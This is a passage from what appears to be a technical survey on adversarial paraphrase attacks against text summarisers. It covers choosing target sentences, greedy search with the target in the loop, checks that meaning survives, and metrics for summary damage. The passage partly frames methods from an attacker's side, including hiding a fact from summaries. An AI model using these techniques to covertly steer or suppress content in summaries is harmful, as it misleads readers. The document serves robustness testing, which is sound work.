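Reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail average 3.8 sentences, so the rewriter changes at most about four of the 33 sentences in an article, and fewer if two reference sentences match the same source sentence. In XSum, where the summary is one sentence, it changes one of 19 sentences. Choosing the sentences adds no calls to the target summariser, which the test calls only twice, once before the rewriting and once after.

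Choosing only the closest match is crude for XSum, since one summary sentence often combines facts from several places in the article. When Askari and colleagues rewrote the three closest sentences instead of one, the fall in ROUGE-1 grew only from 2.5% to 3.1%. They also tried matching sentences with ROUGE-1 instead of TF-IDF and found no important difference, but their results show only where the matches fall in the article, not how much damage the rewriting does. Neither method recognises synonyms, so either can miss a source sentence that states the fact in other words.

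Their control experiment supports the rule, since rewriting the same number of randomly chosen other sentences lowered ROUGE much less. However, some of the gap may be an artefact of the scoring. The rule picks the sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the reference, and the rewriter then changes those words. If the summariser reuses the article's phrasing, its summary will share fewer words with the reference, and ROUGE will fall even if the summary reports the same fact. This effect would be smaller for the control sentences because they shared fewer distinctive words with the reference to begin with.

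### Working without a reference summary

A real attacker has no reference summary but can use the target's own summary instead. For relevance paraphrasing, the attacker runs the target once on the original article and matches each sentence of the resulting summary to the article. Askari and colleagues already do this matching to analyse which parts of an article a model draws on, though not to choose sentences for rewriting. The target's summary may even suit an attack better than a reference summary, because it helps the attacker find the sentences the summariser used rather than those a human would have used.

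For leave-one-out ranking, the attacker compares each new summary with the first one:

$$g_i=1-\text{ROUGE}(S(x_{-i}),S(x)).$$

The number of calls stays at 20. The score now measures how much the summary changes, for better or worse, so a deletion that improves the summary also counts as important.

The first summary is also only one of many that a chat model might have written. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) reports that summaries by large language models vary and that evaluations usually rely on a single one. If the target samples its words at random, $g_i$ will be above zero even for sentences that don't matter. Switching off sampling removes most of this noise. Where that isn't possible, the attacker can average over several summaries.

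If the attacker can see the target's probabilities, there is no need to generate new summaries. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep the first response $y$ fixed and measure how much less likely it becomes without each sentence:

$$g_i=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x_{-i}).$$

This still takes 20 passes through the model, but scoring a finished text is much faster than writing one word by word. Scoring also detects effects too small to change the summary. Liu and colleagues reduced the computation further by testing whole paragraphs first, and by using a small model to score the response of a large one from the same family. In some of their tests, the combined shortcuts were more than 300 times faster. The small-model shortcut could help an outsider, who would need only the target's summary and a smaller, openly available model from the same family. But these tests were on answering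 questions about documents, so the results may not carry over to summaries.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) includes tests on news summaries. It deletes random subsets of the source sentences, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because only a few source sentences in CNN/Daily Mail had much effect on any one statement in the summary. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random deletions were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99 passes.

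### Rewriting the opening sentences

Thota and Nilizadeh use the rule that takes the least work. Given a set of articles on one story, they rewrite the first two or three sentences of the first article. They chose these sentences because news stories put the important facts first, so summarisers learn to give openings more weight, and because summarisers may also favour whichever document comes first in the set. Their character and word edits, unlike the paraphrases, require a summary, because they alter only important words that also appear in it.

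Rewriting an article's opening is a useful test only if the summariser draws on it. Using the first three sentences as the summary works far better on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum, so the opening is probably a better target in CNN/Daily Mail. A tester can check whether a summariser relies on the opening by summarising a few dozen articles and matching the summary sentences to their positions in the source. If few of them come from the opening, rewriting it will make the summariser look robust because the test has missed the sentences the summaries draw on.

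### Greedy search with the target in the loop

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, let the target decide both which sentence to rewrite and which paraphrase to use. Their targets were classifiers of fake news, spam and Yelp reviews. They prepare up to 15 paraphrases of each sentence, filtered for similarity of meaning, and then search:

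1. Try every paraphrase of every sentence, one at a time, and run the target on each altered document.
2. Keep the replacement that does the most damage.
3. Repeat, starting from the altered document, until the classifier is at least 70% confident in the wrong label or the search reaches its limit. The limit was 20% of sentences for news and reviews, and 60% for emails.

Their pseudo-code differs in that it updates the document after each sentence instead of comparing all the sentences first, so a single pass could exceed the limit.

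To attack a summariser, the tester would replace the classifier's confidence with a measure of how much the summary differs from the first one. For a 19-sentence article, the first round takes $19\times15=285$ calls. If the search never rewrites a sentence twice, the next three rounds take 270, 255 and 240 calls, bringing the total for all four to 1,050. Using gradients would take less computation, but Lei and colleagues use them only for word swaps, since a paraphrase shifts the positions of the words.

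A sensible compromise is to rank the sentences first and then try 15 paraphrases of each of the top four in turn. This takes $20+4\times15=80$ calls and adds the feedback that Li and Liu's method lacks. Yoo and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for word swaps. In one test on Yelp reviews, full greedy search succeeded 63.2% of the time and used 1,480 calls per successful attack, while ranking by deletion succeeded 54.3% of the time and used 238 calls. They recommend ranking for long texts.

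A search that chooses sentences by how much rewriting them harms the summary will exaggerate the damage if the summariser samples its output, because it favours versions of the document that happened to get a bad summary. The tester should summarise the final version several more times and report those results.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Finding the best set of sentences to rewrite is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Greedy search can miss the best set, but under one condition it can't miss by much. Let $f(A)$ be the greatest damage that an attacker can do by rewriting only sentences in the set $A$, with $f(\varnothing)=0$. Adding a sentence to $A$ never lowers $f$, because the attacker can leave that sentence alone. The function is submodular if, whenever $A$ is a subset of $B$ and sentence $j$ is in neither,

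$$f(A\cup\{j\})-f(A)\ \ge\ f(B\cup\{j\})-f(B).$$

If rewriting one more sentence helps less when the attacker has already rewritten others, adding the best sentence at each step achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the greatest damage possible with the same number of sentences. Strictly, the guarantee also requires the attacker to reconsider earlier paraphrases at every step, which the practical search doesn't do.

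Lei and colleagues prove submodularity only for two very simple classifiers. One is a convolutional network whose word windows don't overlap and whose output weights are never negative, and the proof considers only replacements that push the output the attacker's way. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit and positive weights. The recurrent classifier in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it, let alone a modern summariser. Yoo and colleagues use evidence from word swaps on classifiers to suggest that attacks on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, may be approximately submodular.

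Submodularity can fail for a summariser when an article states its main fact twice. Rewording one of the two sentences has no effect, because the summariser takes the fact from the other, but rewording both removes the fact from the summary. The second rewrite therefore does more damage after the first than it would alone, which submodularity rules out. Rewording either sentence alone shows no benefit at the first step of greedy search, so the search may never try the pair. Leave-one-out ranking also misses them, because deleting one of the two sentences changes nothing. News articles repeat their main facts often enough for this to matter, and a tester can allow for it by grouping sentences that state the same fact and rewriting them together.

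## Checking that the meaning survived

Because rewriters sometimes drop or change facts, the tester has to compare each rewritten sentence with its original before counting any result. Every automatic check lets some bad paraphrases through, so a sound test combines several.

### Why word overlap isn't enough

Two sentences can share all their words and mean different things. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, made by swapping words and back-translating, which people then judged as paraphrases or not. In one example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" would score a perfect 1.0 on ROUGE-1. Models trained on older paraphrase collections judged fewer than 40% of the PAWS pairs correctly. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised accuracy to 85%.

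The reverse also happens. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid people to keep a sentence's meaning while changing its form as much as possible. The payment in dollars was

$$\text{reward}=\frac{m}{(1+e^{5b})^2},$$

where $m$ is 1 if an entailment model found that each sentence implied the other, and 0 if it didn't. The term $b$ is the pair's BLEURT, a similarity score that a model learned from human ratings and that usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1. A valid paraphrase earned 25 cents at a BLEURT of 0 and 99 cents at −1. "Treatment successful" and "The treatment was succesful" (typo included) scored −0.87, about as low as some pairs with unrelated meanings.

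An ordinary paraphrase detector did badly on these pairs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the labels treated as correct, compared with about 0.35 on an older collection. However, those labels came from the entailment model, not from people, so part of the gap could be due to that model's mistakes.

### Sentence vectors and BERTScore

The most common check turns each sentence into a single vector and measures the angle between the two:

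$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

The paraphrase passes if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is above a threshold. This test catches off-topic output and refusals. It often misses a wrong number or a missing "not", because the rest of the sentence hardly changes and largely determines the embedding.

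The threshold should come from human judgements. People label a sample of paraphrases as good or bad, and the tester tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one that best matches their labels. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, did this with 4,452 labelled paraphrases and chose 0.75. One paraphrase still passed after changing "family with young kids" to "family for young kids". A good formal rewrite of a passage about a candidate who "completely bombed" part of an interview failed because so much of the wording had changed to formal English.

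Researchers can't simply reuse one study's threshold in another. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* also used human judgements to set its threshold at 0.98, but for attacks that swap single words and leave most of the sentence unchanged. With whole-sentence paraphrases, a threshold of 0.98 would probably reject nearly everything worth testing.

BERTScore works the same way, with a cut-off on the score. Chataigner and colleagues found that changing the cut-off made little difference to how well either BERTScore or ROUGE-L matched human judgements. This fits the earlier comparison of rewriters, in which BERTScore gave the highest score to the one that lost facts. A tester who still uses BERTScore should look at precision and recall separately, because the combined score partly hides changes in each. With the original as the reference, a dropped clause lowers recall and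 an added one lowers precision.

### Entailment in both directions

Nighojkar and Licato define two sentences as paraphrases if each entails the other. An entailment model reads a premise and a hypothesis and gives probabilities to three labels: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The tester runs the model twice, swapping the sentences, and accepts the paraphrase $x'$ of $x$ if

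$$\min\big(p(x\Rightarrow x'),\;p(x'\Rightarrow x)\big)\ge\tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ can come from labelled examples, as with cosine similarity. A simpler rule is that the model must choose the label "entails" both times.

The direction in which entailment fails also indicates what went wrong. If the original entails the paraphrase but not the other way round, the rewriter has dropped information, and if only the paraphrase entails the original, it has added some. For example, a T5 rewriter dropped the company's name from "The creator of Atari has launched a new VR company called Modal VR", and the check rejected the paraphrase.

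Entailment models also make mistakes. The one Nighojkar and Licato used accepted "Fracture a leg!" as a paraphrase of "Break a leg!" It rejected a sentence that placed Fort Lauderdale in Florida, apparently because it lacked that geographical fact. An error more worrying for news is that it accepted "The insurance will start in two years" as a paraphrase of "Two years later, the insurance coverage would begin." The two years run from some event in the story in the original, but from now in the paraphrase.

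Added context can prevent some false alarms. If a paraphrase adds the word "Florida" and the article has already mentioned the state, the tester can give the entailment model the surrounding paragraph as the premise, so that the added word follows from the text. But entailment models trained mostly on sentence pairs may be unreliable on long premises, so a paragraph is safer than a whole article.

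Some researchers check only that the paraphrase doesn't contradict the original, as Roth and colleagues did when training their rewriter. This is a much weaker test, because a paraphrase can leave out a fact without contradicting the original.

### Names, numbers and dates

A program can compare names, numbers and dates without judging meaning. It extracts them from the original sentence and the paraphrase, puts them in a standard form so that "15 million" equals "15,000,000", and rejects the paraphrase if the two lists differ. There is no threshold to set, but the tester has to decide which differences to allow. For example, a paraphrase should not be rejected for changing "two miles" to "3.2 kilometres" or for replacing a second mention of a university with "there".

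Matching catches the missing "Modal VR", and it would have caught the sales figure that changed from 59.9 million to 59 million in Roth and colleagues' example. It misses any rewrite that only rearranges the same items, as in the PAWS example, where both flight descriptions contain New York and Florida. Matching would also accept the age of 91 in the television sentence discussed earlier, even though T5 gave that age to the wrong man.

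### Language-model judges

A chat model can judge whether the original and the paraphrase mean the same thing. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 this way while training a rewriter for factual questions. They prompted it to identify the question in the paraphrase, check for added information and changed facts, and then output 1 or 0. The rewriter got no reward for a paraphrase that scored 0.

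That prompt suits questions better than news articles. It forbids additions and changes and requires the paraphrase to keep the main entities and the question's intent, but it doesn't clearly forbid leaving out a detail. A better prompt for articles would ask the judge to list every fact in the original, mark each as kept, changed or missing, list anything new in the paraphrase, and pass it only if nothing was changed, omitted or added.

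The evidence that such judges agree with people is weaker than it looks, because Yu and colleagues compare only overall pass rates. DeepSeek-V3 and two other language models passed between 84% and 87% of the trained rewriter's paraphrases, and human annotators passed 83% on a sample of 100 questions. But a judge that passes 87 pairs out of 100 and a panel that passes 83 could disagree on as many as 30, if they reject none of the same pairs. The tester should have people label a few hundred pairs and count how many the judge labels the same way.

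DeepSeek-V3 was also the most lenient of the three judges, and the rewriter had been trained to produce paraphrases it would approve. A judge should be a different model from the rewriter and should not have been used to train it.

### Human annotation

Human judgments are the standard for all the other checks, but they depend on what annotators are asked. According to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, annotators who rate "similarity" may give high marks to two sentences that differ by a few crucial words. The paper recommends asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and accepting a text if its average is at least 4. The two synonym-swapping attacks it evaluated averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

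A simpler method is to collect yes-or-no answers and take the majority. Chataigner and colleagues had two annotators judge each paraphrase and a third settle disagreements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For rewrites into formal style, kappa was 0.75 or higher. For synonym substitutions it was 0.16 to 0.23, barely better than chance. Most of the disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, but some were about meaning. One annotator accepted "avoided a lot of work" for "missed a lot of work", and another didn't. A threshold tuned to labels like these will inherit the confusion, so the tester should ask about meaning and naturalness separately.

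### The Lake Enigma example

Li prints a short news text about a lake under the Antarctic ice, along with the version that the attack produced. The rewriter changed only one sentence:

| Content of the original sentence | In the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| A vast subglacial lake named Lake Enigma | Kept, as a "massive subglacial body of water" |
| Lies under 2 miles of ice | Kept |
| Spans 100 square miles | Kept |
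| Thought to have been isolated for over 15 million years | Missing |
| Expected to hold ancient microbial life | Kept |

The missing clause is 12 of the sentence's 38 words, and the fact it states appears nowhere else in the text. That fact matters to the story because the lake's long isolation makes the life in it so interesting. Li doesn't mention the omission. The study's only measure of meaning is an average similarity between BERT word vectors, and the algorithm has no step that rejects a bad paraphrase.

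Word overlap doesn't clearly show whether the meaning survived. The paraphrase has 28 words and shares 18 with the 38-word original, so its ROUGE-1 is $2\times18/(38+28)=0.55$, but a thorough and faithful paraphrase could easily score the same.

**Sentence vectors** would probably pass it at a threshold of 0.75, since both versions are about the same lake, ice and microbes.

**BERTScore** would probably pass it too, because even the words of the missing clause get partial credit for their nearest matches. If those 12 words average 0.80 and the other 26 average 0.95, recall is $(26\times0.95+12\times0.80)/38=0.90$, precision is 0.95, and the combined score is 0.93, about average for Llama-2's ordinary paraphrases.

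The result of an **entailment** test depends on its direction. The original entails the paraphrase, so the paraphrase passes a one-way test in that direction, and it also passes a test for contradictions. But the paraphrase doesn't entail the original, because it doesn't indicate how long the lake has been isolated. It should therefore fail the two-way test, as the paraphrase did in the similar Atari case.

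**Number matching** fails it at once. The original contains 2, 100 and 15 million, and the paraphrase contains only 2 and 100.

A language-model judge using the prompt from *Hallucination-R1* could pass or fail the paraphrase, because it neither adds nor changes anything. A judge that had to list the facts one by one should fail the paraphrase.

**Human annotators** might well call the two sentences similar. They should say no if the question is whether all the information survived.

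Even a crude limit on the change in length, such as the 30 characters that Roth and colleagues allowed, would have rejected this paraphrase, which is about 50 characters shorter than the original.

The summary did get worse after the attack. The original summary reported the discovery and its possible value for understanding ancient microbes. The new one stated that scientists had "warned of risks in studying it due to contamination and unknown dangers". Neither version of the article mentions contamination or danger, so the new summary is wrong for both. But the rewriter changed the content as well as the wording, so the example can't show that wording alone caused the error. Putting the clause back into the paraphrase and running the summariser again would test this.

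### How often automatic paraphrases are valid

Chataigner and colleagues provide the most detailed human-checked figures. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for five specific kinds of edit to short passages from a test of social bias. A paraphrase was valid if it followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. Each invalid paraphrase has one recorded error type, which makes it possible to work out how many failed because the meaning had changed:

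| Type of edit | Valid: GPT-4o | Valid: DeepSeek | Changed meaning: GPT-4o | Changed meaning: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92% | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| Prepositions | 82% | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% | 9% | 20% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% | 0% | 1% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33% | 39% | 21% | 11% |

Most of the failures were recorded for reasons other than a change of meaning. Two-thirds of the active-passive edits were invalid, partly because the models also swapped in synonyms or never changed the voice. The last two columns matter more for a paraphrase attack, and their figures may be slightly low, since a paraphrase with another recorded error could also have changed the meaning.

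Even a modest error rate per sentence can affect many articles. If one paraphrase in ten changes the meaning, errors are independent, and the attack rewrites four sentences per article, then $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%, of the articles will contain at least one altered fact.

Chataigner and colleagues filtered paraphrases automatically, using a cosine similarity threshold and checks on naturalness and on whether the model had followed the instruction. The filter helped only slightly with active-passive paraphrases. People judged 43% of those that passed to be valid, compared with about 37% of all active-passive paraphrases. For synonyms, the filter did no better than accepting everything. It worked much better on prepositions, where 89% of the accepted paraphrases were valid.

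Generating several candidates is more effective, provided there is a way to pick out the valid ones. Only 62% of DeepSeek's synonym paraphrases were valid, but 98% of the passages had at least one valid version among the five. If no candidate passes, Chataigner and colleagues keep the original sentence. A tester who does this should report how many sentences stayed unchanged.

Other studies give very different rates because they use different rewriters and judges. Nighojkar and Licato's T5 model produced mutually entailing paraphrases in 60% of attempts on one collection of mostly news sentences, but in only 23% on tweets. These rates are lower than a typical rewriter's would be, because Nighojkar and Licato trained the model to change the wording as much as possible, and it made up to 50 attempts at each difficult sentence. The human writers achieved 65% on the same test, though this includes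 drafts they checked and then revised.

In *Hallucination-R1*, the share of paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 accepted ranged from 65% for a small untrained rewriter to 99% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B mostly produced near-copies, which makes its 99% less impressive. DeepSeek-V3's own paraphrases were much more varied and still had a 96% acceptance rate, but DeepSeek-V3 was judging its own output.

Some studies check meaning without looking at the paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* infers from the tested models' answers that its paraphrased exam questions kept their meaning. Adding more paraphrases steadily increased the number of different answers, reversing the order of the paraphrases made little difference, and average accuracy was the same on the first paraphrase as on the fifth. But the pattern would be the same if all the paraphrases had lost some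 of the meaning. The paper acknowledges that manual checks are still needed.

### What strict checks do to attack success

Stricter checks can eliminate most of an attack's successes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* kept the search method of TextFooler, a word-substitution attack on classifiers, but required replacement words to be much closer in meaning to the originals. The cosine similarity between the original and rewritten sentences also had to reach 0.98, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. Average human ratings for meaning preservation rose from 3.1–3.4 to 3.9–4.2. The attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets, with a drop of at least 71 percentage points on each.

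The rule on individual words was the main restraint on the attack. Without it, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time, even with the cosine threshold and the grammar checker still in place. A high cosine threshold therefore did little by itself. Whole-sentence paraphrasing has no equivalent of the word rule, because the words of the original and the paraphrase don't line up one to one, so entailment and fact matching have to replace it.

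Unequal checks also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of an older method, GeneticAttack, because its rules about preserving meaning were looser. When both had to meet the same strict rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), although it needed far more queries.

These results are for word swaps and classifiers, and the paper doesn't establish how models would cope with paraphrase attacks that strictly preserve meaning. The drop could be smaller for a good rewriter, because its sentences are better to begin with. But a summarisation study that doesn't filter its paraphrases can't show how much of the damage it reports would remain after filtering.

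### Same facts, different emphasis

A paraphrase can keep every fact and still change what a good summary should contain. Compare these two sentences:

- The company cut 400 jobs after its profits fell by 12%.
- The company's profits fell by 12%, after which it cut 400 jobs.

A paraphrase can change a sentence's emphasis even when the two versions entail each other and their numbers match. If the original stresses job cuts and the paraphrase stresses profits, someone summarising the article in a few words might reasonably lead with the job cuts in the first case and the profits in the second. A summariser that did the same would be responding correctly to the text, but anyone judging it by the fall in ROUGE would conclude that the paraphrase had damaged its summary.

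Mutual entailment is necessary for a fair attack but not sufficient, because it covers only which facts are true. "A and B" entails "B and A", so even moving an article's opening sentence to the end would usually pass. A summariser also has to select the important facts, using clues from their order, the subject of each sentence, and what the writer has put in a subordinate clause.

Tasks with a single correct answer avoid most of this difficulty. Chataigner and colleagues changed "two people came into the lawyer's office" to "the lawyer's office was entered by two people" and asked Gemma 3 12B which of the two people couldn't understand the discussion. The passage doesn't contain the answer. With the original wording, the model correctly answered that it couldn't tell, but with the passive wording it chose the man in the wheelchair. A change in emphasis doesn't justify the different answer,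 because the correct answer is the same for both versions.

Li's thesis describes paraphrasing attacks as preserving factual accuracy "while modifying rhetorical emphasis", and treats this as a threat, which it is if someone rewords political news to steer its summaries. But a changed summary is ambiguous evidence that the summariser is fragile when the rewording has also changed the emphasis.

The tester can resolve some cases by looking at how the summary changed. In Li's second example, the rewriter changes a sentence about archaeologists discovering a Viking burial site from active to passive. The facts stay the same, except that a "preserved" longship becomes "well-preserved". The new summary adds that some researchers warned the site "could be cursed". Neither version of the article mentions a curse, so no shift of emphasis could justify this claim, and it would be an error under either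 wording.

A summary that is accurate but picks different facts is harder to judge. One solution is to show people the original and rewritten articles with both summaries, without revealing which summary came from which article, and ask them to match each article with the summary that suits it better. If they tend to match them correctly, the summariser was probably following a difference in emphasis between the articles. If they have no preference for either article, the summariser probably reacted to wording that shouldn't have mattered.

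Another solution is to test synonym edits, which keep the clause order, separately from edits that reorder the text. If the summaries change as much with synonyms as with reordering, emphasis is unlikely to be the main cause. Separating the types can also reveal effects that cancel out in an average. Changing active to passive lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation, while unrestricted paraphrasing changed it by −3.5% and +0.2% respectively. But active-passive edits were the least reliable type, so some of that difference may come from bad paraphrases.

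### A recommended order of checks

It makes sense to run the quick checks first, so that fewer paraphrases need the slower ones. Before starting, the tester should label a few hundred of the chosen rewriter's paraphrases by hand and use them to set every threshold.

1. **Remove obvious failures.** Reject refusals, near-copies and large changes in length. A low cosine threshold can also catch sentences that have gone off the subject.
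2. **Match names, numbers and dates.** Ask the rewriter for a new version if anything is missing or new, unless the difference is one of the forgivable kinds.
3. **Test entailment in both directions.** Use the surrounding paragraph as the premise where a sentence depends on it.
4. **Use a language-model judge.** Have it compare the two versions fact by fact, and choose a model that is neither the rewriter nor the target summariser.
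5. **Have people read a random sample of what passed.** They should judge the sentences in context and not know how the summaries changed. If they find 5 errors in 100 paraphrases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so a small sample can't certify a rewriter as safe.
6. **Have people read every paraphrase behind the largest changes in the summaries.** A missing fact is an easy way to change a summary, so bad paraphrases are likely to be concentrated there. The readers should also check whether the emphasis has moved.

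## Measuring whether the summary really changed

The choice of measure can decide whether an attack appears to work. When Askari and colleagues reworded CNN/Daily Mail articles, Llama-2's summaries lost 21.2% of their ROUGE-2 score and 7.4% of their ROUGE-1, but only 0.3% of their BERTScore. GPT-3.5's average grade for the summaries, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.811 to 4.809. BERTScore's narrow range explains some of the gap, but the measures also capture different aspects of a summary.

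### A fall in ROUGE

The usual measure of success is how far the summary's ROUGE against the reference falls. Its main flaw is that the rewriter changes the article while the reference stays the same. One of Llama-2's paraphrases shows the effect. Suppose that the reference summary repeats a sentence of the original article word for word:

| Reference and original sentence | Reworded sentence | Words in common |
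|---|---|---|
| They were exposed to Ebola | They encountered Ebola | They, Ebola |
| in Sierra Leone in March, | in Sierra Leone in March, | in, Sierra, Leone, in, March |
| but none developed the deadly virus. | yet none of them contracted the fatal infection. | none, the |

Before the attack, a summariser that copies this sentence scores 1.0 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. After the attack, it copies the reworded sentence, which also has 16 words and shares nine of them with the original, so ROUGE-1 is $9/16=0.56$. The two versions share only five of their 15 pairs of adjacent words, so ROUGE-2 is $5/15=0.33$. ROUGE-2 falls further because changing one word usually changes two pairs. It drops by two-thirds even though the summariser selected the same content both times.

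ROUGE can also give a high score to a false summary. A summary that kept the reference's wording but ended "and all developed the deadly virus" would score 0.88 on ROUGE-1 and 0.80 on ROUGE-2, far above the accurate summary.

A tester can estimate how much of a fall in score comes from wording alone by scoring the original sentences directly against the reference, without running the summariser, and then scoring their reworded versions. If the summaries' scores fall by no more than this, the fall gives little reason to think that the summariser chose different content. The tester can also put the reference through the rewriter and score each summary against whichever version of the reference it matches better.

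ROUGE has problems beyond paraphrase. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) used news summaries in which experts had marked every unit of information. On average, at most 25% of a summary's ROUGE score came from words in phrases that stated the same information as the reference. For BERTScore the figure was 15%. Much of the rest came from shared topic words and from words like "the". Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore helps with synonyms, but the score still doesn't measure shared facts.

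The score also depends on who wrote the reference. In *References Matter*, the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of the same article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, across 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. A fall of several points on a single article is well within the variation in scores among acceptable human summaries.

### Weighing the output against the input

Michel and colleagues' criterion, $s_{src}+d_{tgt}>1$, partly corrects for this by requiring the output to lose more of its score than the input lost in similarity. In the Ebola example, the two versions of the sentence have a ROUGE-1 similarity of 0.5625, and the copied summary loses 0.4375 of its score. The total is exactly 1, so the criterion correctly counts the attack as a failure.

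That verdict depends on using the same score for input and output. Suppose the tester kept ROUGE for the summaries but measured the inputs with a score that recognises synonyms, and the input pair scored 0.95. The total would be 1.39, and a harmless rewording would count as a successful attack.

The result also depends on how much text the tester compares. If the attack rewrites one sentence in a 19-sentence article, the other 18 are identical, and the average similarity across the article is about 0.98. The attack then succeeds if the summary loses only a little over 2% of its score. Measuring similarity on the rewritten sentences alone makes the test stricter.

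One of Michel and colleagues' examples shows how a poor score can make the criterion give the wrong result. They scrambled letters in a short French sentence that means "It was in July 1969". The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. Their character-based score, chrF, showed no damage, probably because the reference also begins with "This is". The two French versions also scored only 54% for similarity, although a French reader would have no trouble with the typos. The attack therefore counted as a failure, even though it had damaged the translation without changing the meaning of the input.

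In one comparison, chrF correlated with human ratings of English outputs at 0.50, METEOR (a word-matching score that allows synonyms) at 0.48, and BLEU at 0.36, so even chrF is only a rough substitute for human judgement.

### Comparing the two summaries directly

A tester can avoid using the reference by comparing the summaries produced before and after the attack. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) uses the same approach to test systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. One language-model judge checks that the edited documents still contain the evidence needed for the answer, and another checks that the old and new answers are equivalent. The first check is important because whether an edit preserves the meaning can depend on its size, whatever the tester intended.

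Comparing two summaries directly measures how much the summary changed, but not whether it got worse, since two different summaries can both be good. The measure also needs to ignore differences in wording. Otherwise the Ebola problem will recur, with the first summary in place of the reference.

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) proposes turning a reference summary into questions with known answers and counting how many can be answered correctly from the summary being evaluated. To test an attack this way, the tester can write the questions from the first summary. "Where did they encounter Ebola?" and "How many of them became ill?" have the same answers in both versions of the example, so the score would stay at 100%. The tester should also write questions from the second summary and try to answer them from the first, because a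 claim that appears only in the second would otherwise be missed.

### Chosen words and chosen sentences

Some attacks have a goal that a program can check exactly. Cheng and colleagues set two such goals in *Seq2Sick* for attacks on models that write a headline from a single sentence of about 30 to 36 words.

The first goal was to remove every word of the original output. Let $s_t$ be the word at position $t$ in the original headline, and $z_t^{(y)}$ the model's score for word $y$ at that position after the attack. The attack succeeds if

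$$s_t\neq\arg\max_y z_t^{(y)}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

This condition only stops a word from reappearing in the same position, so a successful attack can still reuse words from the old headline. One changed "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which shares three of its five words with the original. Adding "new" to the front of "floods on yangtze river continue" would also count as a complete change, since every word moves along by one. The reported success rates of 84% to 86%, after changing two or three words of the input, therefore don't measure how often all the old words were removed from the headline.

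The second goal was to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. This test does what it says, and the results show how quickly the task gets harder:

| Keywords required | Success rate | Average number of input words changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6–99.8% | 2.0–2.3 |
| 2 | 87.6–96.5% | 5.0–5.6 |
| 3 | 37.4–43.0% | 8.9–9.4 |

However, the attacks often changed the input's meaning. To get "police arrest" into a headline about food shortages, one attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". Cheng and colleagues checked meaning by running a sentiment classifier on 500 sentences, and the sentiment changed in only 2.2% of them. But sentiment is a poor measure of meaning. Another attack replaced "congolese rebels" with "nordic detectives", which changes who the story is about but could easily leave its sentiment the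 same.

Keyword tests are still useful in a paraphrase attack when the tester cares about one claim. In Li's Lake Enigma example, the tester could check for "contamination", which appeared only in the second summary. If the claim should stay in the summary, the tester also has to accept synonyms, because the rewriter may have replaced the keyword in the article.

Thota and Nilizadeh measure the reverse goal, whether an attack keeps a chosen sentence out of the summary. This measure fits an attacker who wants to hide a fact, but the tester needs to match sentences by meaning, because matching by shared words could make a reworded sentence look absent when the summary still reports its content.

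### Loss of factual consistency

An attack does clear harm if it makes the summariser state something that the article doesn't support. Automatic factual-consistency metrics check for this by comparing the summary with the article, so they need no reference summary. They don't measure coverage, so a summary that omits the main point can still score perfectly.

These metrics also react to wording. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, took existing summaries from three collections: 260 of science fiction stories, 351 of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 of computer science papers. They had GPT-4o edit each summary in seven ways that were supposed to keep it consistent with the source, such as paraphrasing it, replacing words with synonyms or adding an unrelated sentence from the source.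 They then scored the original and edited summaries with six metrics:

- **SummaC-Conv and SummaC-ZS** use an entailment model to compare sentences of the summary with sentences of the source.
- **BARTScore** measures how probable the summary is, according to BART, given the source.
- **AlignScore and MiniCheck** are models trained to judge whether a source supports a claim.
- **UniEval** has a version of T5 answer yes-or-no questions about the summary.

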